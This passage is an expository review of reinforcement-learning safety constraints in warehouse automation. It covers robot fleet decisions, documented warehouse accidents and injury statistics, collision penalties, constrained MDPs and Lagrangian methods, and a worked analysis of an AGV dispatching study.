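# Safety constraints for reinforcement learning in warehouse and logistics automation: what has been tried and what remains unverified

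## How automated warehouses work and where reinforcement learning enters

In an automated warehouse, machines carry goods between storage and the stations where people or robot arms pick and pack them. A large site runs hundreds of mobile robots at once, and software decides where each one goes. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to produce this software. A controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. Trial and error with heavy machines can cause accidents, so researchers add safety constraints, meaning any mechanism that keeps collisions and other dangerous behaviour rare or impossible. The appropriate mechanism depends on who can get in a robot's way and which decisions the learned controller makes.

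### Layouts, and where the people are

In cube storage, bins stand in stacks inside an aluminium frame with no aisles, and robots drive over the top. The Norwegian manufacturer AutoStore sells a well-known version. Its robots bring bins to operators at workstations called ports, according to the company's *Solution FAQs*. When the wanted bin lies deep in a stack, several robots lift off the bins above it and put them back afterwards, as Intel explains in a brochure on the system. After use, a bin goes back on top, so slow-selling stock gradually sinks. One central controller manages the traffic, according to AutoStore's *5 Components to Success*. Operators stay at the ports, away from the driving surface, but maintenance workers go onto it, and in 2024 AutoStore announced a motorised vehicle for them to ride there.

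Shelf-carrying robots drive within a fenced field. Kiva Systems put its first permanent installation into service in 2006. In its system, a low robot drives under a shelving unit about three feet square (a pod), lifts it, and carries it to a station at the edge of the field, where a worker takes out the items for an order (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, 2008). Robots can drive under parked shelves when empty but have to keep to the aisles when loaded (*E-commerce warehousing*, 2021). Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and now also runs sortation floors, where robots of similar size carry single packages to the chute for their destination (Amazon Robotics, *DeepFleet*, 2025).

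People sometimes work inside the fenced areas where Amazon's shelf-carrying robots operate, though Amazon says only authorised specialists may enter. Fortune (2019) interviewed a worker in Connecticut whose job was to go behind the chain-link fence to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam. She wore a belt that signalled the nearest robots to stop and the others to slow down or change course. Amazon reports that 25 to 30 people per shift wear a vest with the same function at one Californian site.

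Other warehouses keep the racks fixed and send machines along them. Cranes run the length of an aisle and reach many levels. Shuttles and small robots carry cases or totes (open boxes) through the aisles, and some climb the racks. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Symbotic and Hai Robotics among the makers. People work at the stations where the goods come out. The corridors can be very narrow. Tang and colleagues modelled one existing warehouse as a grid with 691 free cells, 470 of them in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stops to load blocks every robot behind it.

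The last group of machines works in aisles that people also use. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) follow set routes and have carried heavy loads such as paper rolls and engine blocks since the 1950s. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) plan their own routes and need no previously installed infrastructure to navigate (Keith and La, 2024, *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment*). Some AMRs accompany human pickers and take the picked goods back to the depot (*Operations & Supply Chain Management*, 2025). Automated forklifts move pallets through similar aisles. Amazon's Proteus, unveiled in 2022, was the company's first robot meant to work outside caged-off areas (Mui, 2022, *The Amazon robots are here*). Because no fence protects people in these aisles, safety depends on the robot's sensors and a safety-rated stop.

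### One order, three decisions

*Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes how Kiva's system processes orders. Suppose a customer buys a book. A worker at a replenishment station has already put copies into a bin on a pod, and a robot has parked that pod in the storage area. The order joins a pool that may hold hundreds of others. The software assigns it to a station, ideally one where other open orders need products from the same pods. The software then selects a pod that holds the book and a robot to fetch that pod.

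The robot drives to the pod, carries it to the station, and joins the queue. It stands still while the operator picks, which takes between four seconds and two minutes, and then takes the pod to a free parking space. The operator puts the book into a carton, and a conveyor takes the finished carton to shipping, which it has to reach before a particular truck leaves.

Three kinds of decision come up along the way:

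1. *Assignment*: which robot takes the task. Closely related choices are which pod it fetches, for which station, and where the pod goes afterwards.
2. *Routing*: which cells the robot crosses, and when. With many robots this becomes multi-agent path finding, the problem of computing routes so that no two robots occupy the same place at the same time.
3. *Motion*: what speed and steering the robot applies from moment to moment.

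Kiva's control software has the same order, with resource allocation at the top, then path planning, then motion control. It also has a task-planning layer right after resource allocation. Mistakes in assignment, routing and motion control have different consequences. A bad assignment mostly wastes time, though it can also crowd one part of the floor. A bad route can bring two robots to the same cell or leave a group of them unable to move. A bad motion command can make a robot hit a person even when the assignment and route were sensible.

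### Rules and search, and the case for learning

In Kiva's system, simple scoring rules handled assignment. To choose a pod, for instance, the software weighed its distance against the number of needed products on it. Each robot's software planned routes with A\*, a textbook search method that first extends the partial path with the shortest estimated total length, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Wurman and colleagues considered treating allocation as one large optimisation problem but rejected this as impractical. Orders arrive all day and need immediate decisions, there may be tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bins, and the best choice depends on traffic and on how fast each worker picks.

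Newer planners are stronger but belong to the same family. Tang and colleagues start from one that pairs robots with tasks by Hungarian matching, which finds the pairings with the lowest total cost, and then searches for collision-free joint moves. *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2019) states that most control software in cube storage consists of hand-written expert systems, programs in which engineers have specified what a robot should do in each situation.

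Andersen and colleagues want to replace those programs because they consider the systems too complex for hand-made rules to perform near the optimum. That is plausible, but they do not measure the shortfall. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, give a more specific reason. Warehouse robots receive a new task as soon as they finish the old one, so their current routes affect later congestion. A planner that resolves only the next few conflicts can lead the fleet into a jam. RL optimises a sum of future rewards, which in principle lets it accept a small delay now to avoid a large one later.

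According to the same paper, learned methods do not yet consistently beat search in this continuous setting. The paper's own design keeps the search and uses learning only to choose the order in which the robots plan their paths. A general planner can also be improved without RL. Tang and colleagues had AI coding agents rewrite theirs for one particular floor, which raised throughput (tasks completed per unit of time) by 22 to 60%. These gains were measured in simulation, and part of them came from using computing time that the original planner had left idle.

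At the assignment level, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses RL to choose which tote goes to which human or robot station. *E-commerce warehousing* is about a learned rule for where to park a shelf after picking.

It is harder to tell how much commercial fleets already rely on learning for control. In July 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Amazon had announced DeepFleet, a model the company said lets robots coordinate their routes in real time. The technical paper, *DeepFleet*, measures how well four neural networks, trained on records of past robot movement, predict what the robots will do over the next 60 seconds. The network that best predicted position was off by 8.7 metres on average, after the evaluators aligned the timing of the predicted and actual paths. Amazon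 Robotics presents the networks as a base that later work could adapt with RL or other methods. The results measure forecasting accuracy, not how safely or how well such a model would control a fleet.

### The learning problem on a small grid

RL needs the task in a standard form, the Markov decision process (MDP). Take a floor of nine cells, three by three. A robot with a bin starts in one corner, and the port is in the opposite corner. The MDP then has these parts:

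- The *state* is what describes the situation at one step. Here it is the robot's cell.
- The *action* is what the robot does next: move to a neighbouring cell, or wait.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A wheel may slip, for example, and leave the robot where it was.
- The *reward* is a number for each step. Let it be −1 for every step, plus 10 on the step that reaches the port.
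- The *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi \right]$$

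Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes.

If no wheel slips, the shortest route takes four steps, and its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 7.29, or about 3.85. If a second robot crosses the first one's path and the first waits two steps for it to pass, the trip takes six steps and the return falls to about 1.22. Waiting therefore lowers the return by about 2.63, while a collision carries no penalty because the designer left collisions out of the reward. The designer could add a penalty for collisions or set a separate limit on them (a constrained MDP). Neither helps much while the state contains only the robot's own cell, because the policy then has no information about where the second robot is.

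Real floors need much larger states. In *DeepFleet*, each robot has a position, a heading, a goal and a load status, and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The floor in *Late Autumn* has 100 robots on 691 cells, and there are more than 10^280 ways to place them, before counting their tasks. No table could list an action for each state, so the policy is usually a neural network that has to generalise from its training data. The other two levels fit the same scheme. In the tote-allocation problem, the state includes the queue lengths at human and robot stations, and the action is where to send a tote. In motion control, the actions can be continuous, such as how much thrust to apply.

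### Safety in training and safety after deployment

An RL controller learns what an action does by taking it. Its choices are close to random at first, and most methods keep some randomness later so that the controller does not settle too early on a mediocre strategy. Even with a collision penalty, the robot on the nine-cell floor would typically have to hit the other robot, probably many times, before the penalty changed its behaviour. Andersen and colleagues note that methods which learn directly from experience need millions of samples. At one decision per second, one robot would have to drive non-stop for eleven and a half days to collect a million. Their warehouse simulator produced a million samples per second.

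*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe RL as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". A method can meet the constraints in one phase but not the other. Training in a simulator harms nobody, but that alone is little evidence of how the finished policy will behave among real machines.

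Andersen and colleagues propose a system that learns a model of the warehouse floor from observations of the existing expert system running the warehouse, then trains a new controller inside that model. They write that this isolation "guarantees safety during training". For the physical floor, this follows from the design, because the learner never commands a real robot during training, but they did not test it as a safety property. The argument no longer applies once the trained controller takes over from the expert system, as they intend.

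If a controller keeps learning during operation, both requirements apply at once. Amazon told the press that DeepFleet learns continuously, but did not make clear whether it updates on a live floor or is periodically retrained elsewhere. The difference matters greatly for safety because test results for last month's policy may not hold for this month's.

A policy that no longer changes can still encounter situations that were absent from its training. During one Kiva deployment, an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the robot floor to reach the rafters. Staff blocked off the area in the software, and the robots went around it and kept the order pickers supplied. The robots could do this because A\* searches whatever map the operators give it. A learned routing policy cannot be relied on to do the same unless its designers trained it on partly blocked floors or left a conventional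 planner in charge of the final path.

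## What goes wrong on a warehouse floor

Collisions are the obvious danger on a floor full of robots. People also get hurt when they go in to deal with a stalled machine, when a machine damages a dangerous product, or when robots set a pace that wears them out. The main hazards are these:

1. *A robot hits another robot or the structure.* Three robots crashed into each other in 2021 at a London warehouse of the online supermarket Ocado, according to Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*.
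2. *A robot hits or crushes a person.* Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 23 accidents with mobile robots in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. These caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.
3. *A load falls or tips.* The evidence here is thin. Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, reported that a can had fallen off a shelf at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, but officials later gave another cause.
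4. *Robots stall or block one another, and people go in to clear them.* The extreme case is deadlock, in which none of the robots can proceed. In June 2021 a man was working on one AGV when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* takes this from the files of the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).
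5. *A collision or a damaged product causes a fire or a chemical release.* The Ocado collision apparently started a major fire, and the can in New Jersey put 24 workers in hospital.
6. *Machine-paced work strains the body.* Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, associate warehouse robots with a 77% increase in non-severe injuries.

One hazard can lead to another. At Ocado, hazard 1 led to hazard 5, and in the oldest case on record, hazard 4 led to hazard 2.

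### People among the machines

Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in an accident with a robot, worked in an automated storage system at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Litton Industries had built the five-storey system, in which one-ton transfer vehicles with mechanical arms carried castings to and from the shelves. On 25 January 1979 the system was giving wrong inventory readings, and Williams, who was 25, had to fetch parts by hand. He had climbed to the third level of the rack when the arm of a vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). Half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

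Williams's family sued Litton, and in 1983 a jury awarded his estate $10 million, finding too few safety measures to prevent such an accident. Litton later settled without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had let Williams into the rack without using the lockout, the procedure that shuts the machine down before anyone enters. The courts rejected the claim because Litton had already settled.

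The accounts don't mention a learned controller, and a machine from 1979 is very unlikely to have had one. They don't describe any erratic movement either. The vehicle seems to have been doing its ordinary work, with no safeguard to stop it while a man was in its path.

Two later deaths happened in a similar way, though both involved fixed robots in factories. Hackaday recounts that in 1981 Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot arm instead of opening the fence, which would have cut the power. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. In both cases the safeguard protected only people who entered through the gate. Hackaday does not mention learned control in either account.

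A controller can therefore put people at risk without making a bad move near them, because if its routes often end in jams, someone has to go in and clear them. Planners can make deadlock rarer, for instance by planning waiting places, but individual robots still fail. Fortune (2024) describes reporters on a tour of an Amazon site watching a worker steer a faulty drive robot with a joystick.

A software change can also endanger people who stay in their usual work area. On 24 May 2019 a woman was labelling pallets beside an AGV. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that her work area, previously excluded, counted as free. The AGV set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her between two pallets. A coworker pressed an emergency stop on the vehicle, but the stop failed, and she went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip (The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures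 Hip When Pinned By AGV*, also from an OSHA file).

That file attributes the accident to a change somebody made to the program and does not mention learning. The accident still matters for learned control because many safety constraints depend on a map of forbidden areas. A learned policy that took its forbidden areas from the same altered map would have been allowed to make the same move. The 2021 file on the broken leg does not specify what kind of software directed the second AGV.

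### The Erith fire and the New Jersey release

Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, caught fire on 16 July 2021. The fire brigade received the call at 12:42, sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. About 800 staff had left before the brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported. The cause was still under investigation when London Fire Brigade published this account in *Warehouse fire* (2021).

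Ocado said the incident "appears to have been caused by the collision of three bots on the grid", according to Logistics Manager. This is good evidence that robots collided, since Ocado had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own system. The statement does not explain why they collided or how the collision produced a fire. It is unclear from the accounts whether a learned controller was directing the robots.

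The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. Ocado credited fire protection added after a safety review in 2019, the year an electrical fault led to the total loss of its Andover warehouse. Ocado still had to cancel thousands of orders at a site that handled up to 150,000 a week. A collision can therefore cost far more than the damage to the robots, and an RL collision penalty set at the price of three broken robots would leave out most of what Ocado lost.

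On 5 December 2018, bear repellent escaped from a nine-ounce can at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and workers had trouble breathing. Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, reports that 24 people, one of them in critical condition, went to five hospitals and that another 30 received treatment on site. The hospitals expected to release all 24 within a day.

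On the day of the accident, Morris reported that a can had fallen off a shelf. The official investigation found instead that "an automated machine" had punctured the can. Headlines called the machine a robot, but the official phrase could equally describe a conveyor or a packing machine. The reports do not identify the machine or specify whether a learned controller was involved. It is therefore safer to classify the accident under hazard 5 and treat it as weak evidence for hazard 3.

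Both accidents appear in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI. It lists The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide* (2021) for the Erith accident and NBC Philadelphia's *Robot Punctures Bear Spray Can* (2018) for the New Jersey one. Their inclusion does not establish that either machine used machine learning.

### Strain, and the dispute over Amazon's injury figures

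Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones. Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to lighter duties but no missed work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

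Given these two percentages, total injuries rise unless severe injuries at the conventional sites outnumber non-severe ones by almost two to one.

Robots probably prevent some severe injuries by taking over long walks and heavy lifting, but add non-severe ones because the remaining work is faster and more repetitive. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, and the researchers attribute at least part of the increase to pace. They also analysed thousands of online posts in which workers said robotic sites were less exhausting but sometimes had picking targets two or three times as high. These posts are unverified, but they are consistent with an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), which reported picking rates of about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and as many as 400 at robotic ones.

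The catalogue entry for the working paper of the same title, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists the method as difference-in-differences-in-differences. In general, such a design compares how injuries change at two groups of sites, then subtracts the same comparison made under different conditions. For example, it might compare sites with and without robots in busy periods, then subtract the same comparison for quiet periods. This removes fixed differences between sites, such as the age of a building, and shocks that affect every site equally. It also removes any other change at the robotic sites that affected busy and quiet periods equally. It cannot remove a change that affected them unequally, such as extra overtime added only at the robotic sites and only in busy weeks.

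Another limit of the study is that most of its data predate Proteus and DeepFleet. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* reports that the data came partly from records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Such Science's summary of the working paper, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, gives over 140 warehouses and an end date of 2020. The study covers one company and cannot trace any single injury to a robot. It also compares sites with and without robots, not learned control with conventional control, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the robots had learned controllers.

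Amazon responds that its global rate of recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 43% from 2019 to 2025, and that its rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell by 70%. In its US warehousing business, it reports that these rates fell by 39% and 79%. None of these figures separates robotic from conventional sites, so they don't contradict the study's comparison. A company's overall injury rate can fall while its robotic sites still have more strains than its conventional ones.

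Amazon has directly compared its robotic and non-robotic sites for one year, 2022. It claims that recordable injuries were 15% lower at the robotic sites and that injuries requiring time off work were 18% lower (Retail Brew, 2023). The 18% figure agrees in direction with the study, but the 15% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's 77% rise in non-severe injuries. However, the years differ, and Amazon's comparison may not adjust for other differences between the sites.

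By contrast, a 2026 study by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, found 7.3 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sorting centres and 5.7 at comparable, less automated warehouses, according to Royal Examiner. Different definitions of a serious injury may explain part of the conflict. Reveal, for instance, counted injuries that led to job restrictions or days off as serious (its report is in the AI Incident Database), while Burtch and colleagues classed most injuries that led to restrictions as non-severe. Amazon has objected that the coalition's earlier reports use old data, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*.

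Other widely quoted numbers compare Amazon with its competitors and do not isolate the effect of robots, which are only one of many differences between them. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center coalition, puts the 2024 injury rate at Amazon's US warehouses 66% above that of other companies' warehouses. A Senate inquiry found 30% more injuries at Amazon than the industry average in 2023, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Amazon rejected the findings (Fortune (2025)).

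Hazard 6 needs different treatment from the others because a controller can make it worse by moving robots more efficiently. Amazon says DeepFleet cut its robots' travel time by 10%, according to Infobae. Faster robots can bring more shelves to a station each hour. Whether the person there then has to pick faster depends on the targets managers set, which a limit on collisions does not affect.

### What official accident data cannot separate

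The count by Sanders and colleagues is the most direct official evidence on mobile robots, but it covers few cases. They found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports, and stationary robots caused 54 of them. The reports are employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and they cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, as *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains. They omit most strains and any collisions that damage only robots.

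Deaths are rarer still. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) counted 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. Stationary robots accounted for 83%, which leaves about seven deaths involving other robots in 26 years. Many victims were maintaining the robot that struck them, which again fits hazard 4. An earlier NIOSH keyword search had found 61 deaths in the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a robot accident. The underlying problem is that injury records have no standard code for robots, as NIOSH is quoted saying in Claims Journal (2019).

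Data from elsewhere mostly cover factories. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, manufacturing accounts for 75% of the injuries, and about three quarters of the claims involve robotic arms. In Korea, 355 of 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing (*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*).

None of these counts is a rate per robot or per hour of operation. Amazon's fleet alone grew from more than 750,000 mobile robots, by the company's earlier count, to over a million robots of all kinds, so a rise in accidents could reflect a larger fleet. The published totals also do not distinguish accidents caused by a bad route from those caused by a failed sensor, a wrong map or a person who bypassed a fence. They do not separate learned controllers from programmed ones either, so they cannot show whether learned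 control has made warehouse floors more or less dangerous.

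## Collision penalties, cost limits and forbidden actions

The simplest way to train an RL controller to avoid collisions is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each one. Suppose a robot reaches a crossing while another vehicle approaches. Each step of waiting reduces its reward by 0.1, and the way is clear after four steps, so waiting reduces the reward by 0.4 in total. Going immediately carries a collision risk of 0.01. With a penalty of P, going reduces the reward by 0.01 × P on average, so waiting is better only if P exceeds 40. With a penalty of 30, a perfectly trained robot would go every time and collide at about one such crossing in a hundred.

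A much larger penalty makes the robot too cautious. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot waits whenever the risk is above 0.0004, or one in 2,500. In a busy aisle, the risk may stay above that level all day, so the robot may never move.

Experiments show that a small collision penalty can fail to prevent collisions, while a large one can discourage exploration or keep a policy from doing its task. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot arm was trained for 15,000 episodes to move around an obstacle. With a collision penalty of 20, it never learned to avoid collisions. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but also explored less. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a more extreme result from a button-pressing task with a greatly increased collision penalty. One training method produced policies that never touched the button. The other started from behaviour that already earned a high reward,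 and its policies still pressed the button.

Designers often add a time penalty to discourage standing still. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) combines a collision reward of −2,000 with a small constant penalty per step, because a boat idling in a safe spot would otherwise receive zero reward and have no incentive to leave. This is not always enough. According to *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two legged robots carrying a load together may wander about instead of advancing if the collision penalty is large. The researchers therefore counted completed trips as well as collisions. Because a fleet that stands still has no collisions, warehouse studies also need both numbers.

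How a simulator handles collisions also affects the result. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm is penalized 0.2 for each step its tip spends inside a pillar, but it can pass through and still reach the goal, whereas a real arm would stop at the first pillar it hit. The researchers chose this setup because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without their extra safety term ended up colliding 100% of the time.

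Even a well-tuned collision penalty trades collisions against delay at a fixed rate. If each step of waiting is penalized by 0.1, a collision penalty of 1,000 treats one collision as equal to 10,000 steps of waiting. It is hard to say whether that rate is right for a dented robot, let alone a worker's broken leg, and it should be rechecked whenever someone changes the rest of the reward.

### A limit instead of a price

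A constrained MDP (CMDP) separates the two quantities. The reward covers the work, a separate cost $c$ counts whatever should stay rare, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi \right] \le d$$

The cost can measure collisions, late jobs or a learned model's uncertainty about what will happen next. If $c$ is 1 for a collision that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, $d$ is roughly the accepted probability of a collision per episode. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a CMDP for emergency driving manoeuvres, on the grounds that adjusting the reward alone gives no formal guarantee against catastrophe. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior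 Trees* (2026) compares a version with penalties to a version with constraints in a simulated warehouse, where a robot with an arm has to fetch items while a forklift drives around.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but the training procedure sets the size of that penalty itself, through a multiplier λ:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

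For any fixed λ, the controller simply learns from the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is the penalty method again. The new part is a second loop. It raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. With a learning rate η, the update is:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{\lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d),\; 0\}$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Material Handling* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to assign transport jobs to AGVs. The multiplier starts at 0.001, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the cost limit is 50. If the measured cost is 80, the new multiplier is 0.001 + 0.0001 × (80 − 50) = 0.004.

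A cost of 80 still takes only 0.32 off a reward whose size, in their problem, is around 1,900 before rescaling. If the cost stayed at 80, λ would need 333 updates in total to reach 1, where one unit of cost counts as much as one unit of reward. The penalty therefore does very little to keep the policy within its cost limit early in training. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that with a small λ the controller may violate the constraint while it learns, but with a large initial λ it may learn too slowly.

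Suppose the robot is allowed one collision per 1,000 crossings. While λ is below 40, it always goes and collides ten times as often as the limit allows. Once λ passes 40, it always waits and never collides. To meet the limit exactly, it would have to go in 10% of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise wait. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise. In practice, λ may keep moving above and below 40, so that the average over many training rounds meets the limit while the policy from any one round may exceed it tenfold.

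Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017 that Kushwaha and colleagues call a landmark, tries to keep every update close to the limit. It looks for the best new policy that differs only slightly from the old one and whose predicted cost stays within $d$. The prediction can be wrong, so the guarantee includes an error term:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

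Here δ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01 and the discount of 0.97 that Hu and colleagues use, the error term is about 152 × ε. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by about 15. The actual overshoot may be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound does not guarantee a hard limit.

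### Assigning AGVs with a limit on lateness

Hu and colleagues call their method RCPOM, short for reward constrained policy optimisation with masking. They tested it in DMH-GYM, a simulator they built, which has eight workstations, a warehouse and a parking area. New jobs keep arriving, and vehicles sometimes break down, drop their job and stand still until repaired.

For each assignment, the policy picks an idle vehicle and one of four traditional dispatching rules, and the rule determines the job. The policy does not steer the vehicles. The rules are first come, first served; earliest due date; nearest vehicle, which selects the job with the closest pickup point; and shortest trip, which also counts the distance from pickup to delivery. The policy therefore has four possible actions per idle vehicle.

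The reward is given only at the end and is the negative of the makespan, the time at which the last vehicle finishes. The cost is the average lateness of the jobs, with a limit of 50 time units.

A different mechanism, an action mask, removes busy and broken vehicles before the policy chooses. The neural network scores each action, and the mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, so converting the scores to probabilities gives those actions practically no chance. If the policy would choose among three vehicles with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first breaks down, the probabilities for the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

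Hu and colleagues also tried an earlier learned scheduler's approach, which reran the policy whenever it selected an unavailable vehicle. This approach timed out because a deterministic policy selects the same unavailable vehicle every time. RCPOM took about two milliseconds per decision.

The tests covered eight training instances and eight new ones, with 30 runs on each. The new instances were mutated versions of the training ones, so they test only a modest change of conditions. The results tables list six RL algorithms for comparison, not the eight mentioned in the abstract, and one of the six is RCPOM without its reward shaping (a constant added to the reward so that it is not always negative). All the learned methods used the mask. The makespans in the table below are averages over the training instances, calculated from the published results.

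| Method | Runs within the lateness limit, training | Runs within the limit, new instances | Average makespan, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPOM | 75% | 74% | 1,901 |
| RCPOM without reward shaping | 56% | 55% | 1,971 |
| IPO (another constrained method) | 61% | 61% | 1,940 |
| L-SAC (fixed multiplier) | 58% | 58% | 1,954 |
| L-PPO (fixed multiplier) | 53% | 57% | 1,941 |
| SAC (no lateness limit) | 62% | 62% | 1,934 |
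| PPO (no lateness limit) | 61% | 62% | 1,940 |
| Earliest due date | 86% | 73% | 1,971 |
| Shortest trip | 53% | 55% | 1,933 |
| Nearest vehicle | 51% | 58% | 1,956 |
| First come, first served | 37% | 35% | 2,062 |
| Random choice | 12% | 11% | 2,112 |

RCPOM was the best of the learned methods on both counts, but a one-line rule, earliest due date, met the limit more often on the training instances and equally often on the new ones. RCPOM's advantage over that rule is a modest gain in speed, with a makespan 3.5% shorter on the training instances. The normalised scores that Hu and colleagues report, 0.97 against 0.66, make the gap look much larger.

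Most of the constrained methods gained little from the constraint. SAC and PPO, which ignored lateness, met the limit about as often as IPO and slightly more often than the two methods with a fixed multiplier. A fleet that finishes early is probably also punctual most of the time. RCPOM did better than all of them, but without reward shaping it met the limit only 56% of the time, so the adjustable multiplier does not explain all of its advantage.

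RCPOM satisfied its lateness constraint when averaged over all eight training instances, but not on every instance. The overall average was about 35, well within the limit, while mean lateness exceeded the limit on the first training instance (56.7) and the first new instance (57.1).

The lateness limit and the mask do not address the safety of people. A policy could satisfy both while sending every AGV through an aisle where someone is working. Hu and colleagues write that masking guarantees "instantaneous safety", by which they mean that no job goes to a busy or broken vehicle. This is useful because such a job may be late or never finish. They state that they left collisions and traffic congestion out of the simulator for simplicity. Its vehicles follow preset paths at one speed, and two on the same stretch do not get in each other's way.

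The group later wrote in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that RCPOM does not satisfy the constraints well enough. They attribute this to reward and lateness both arriving only after the last job, which makes it hard to determine which of the learner's many assignments caused the delay.

Their new method, ACERL, avoids the problem by evaluating whole policies. It makes many slightly altered copies of the policy network, runs each on a training instance, ranks the copies by reward and constraint violation together, and shifts the network towards the better ones. It also chooses training instances by how much they help. According to the abstract, the resulting policies fully satisfy the constraints, which would be a clear improvement on 75%, and performed robustly on 40 further instances with added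 noise. The constraints are still lateness and vehicle availability.

### Totes and emergencies

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon, applies cost limits to a different job, consolidating partly filled totes that waste storage space. People and robots at separate stations move items from "source" totes into "destination" totes. The policy either leaves each tote alone or sends it to a human or robot station as a source or destination. The reward is the number of totes emptied per hour.

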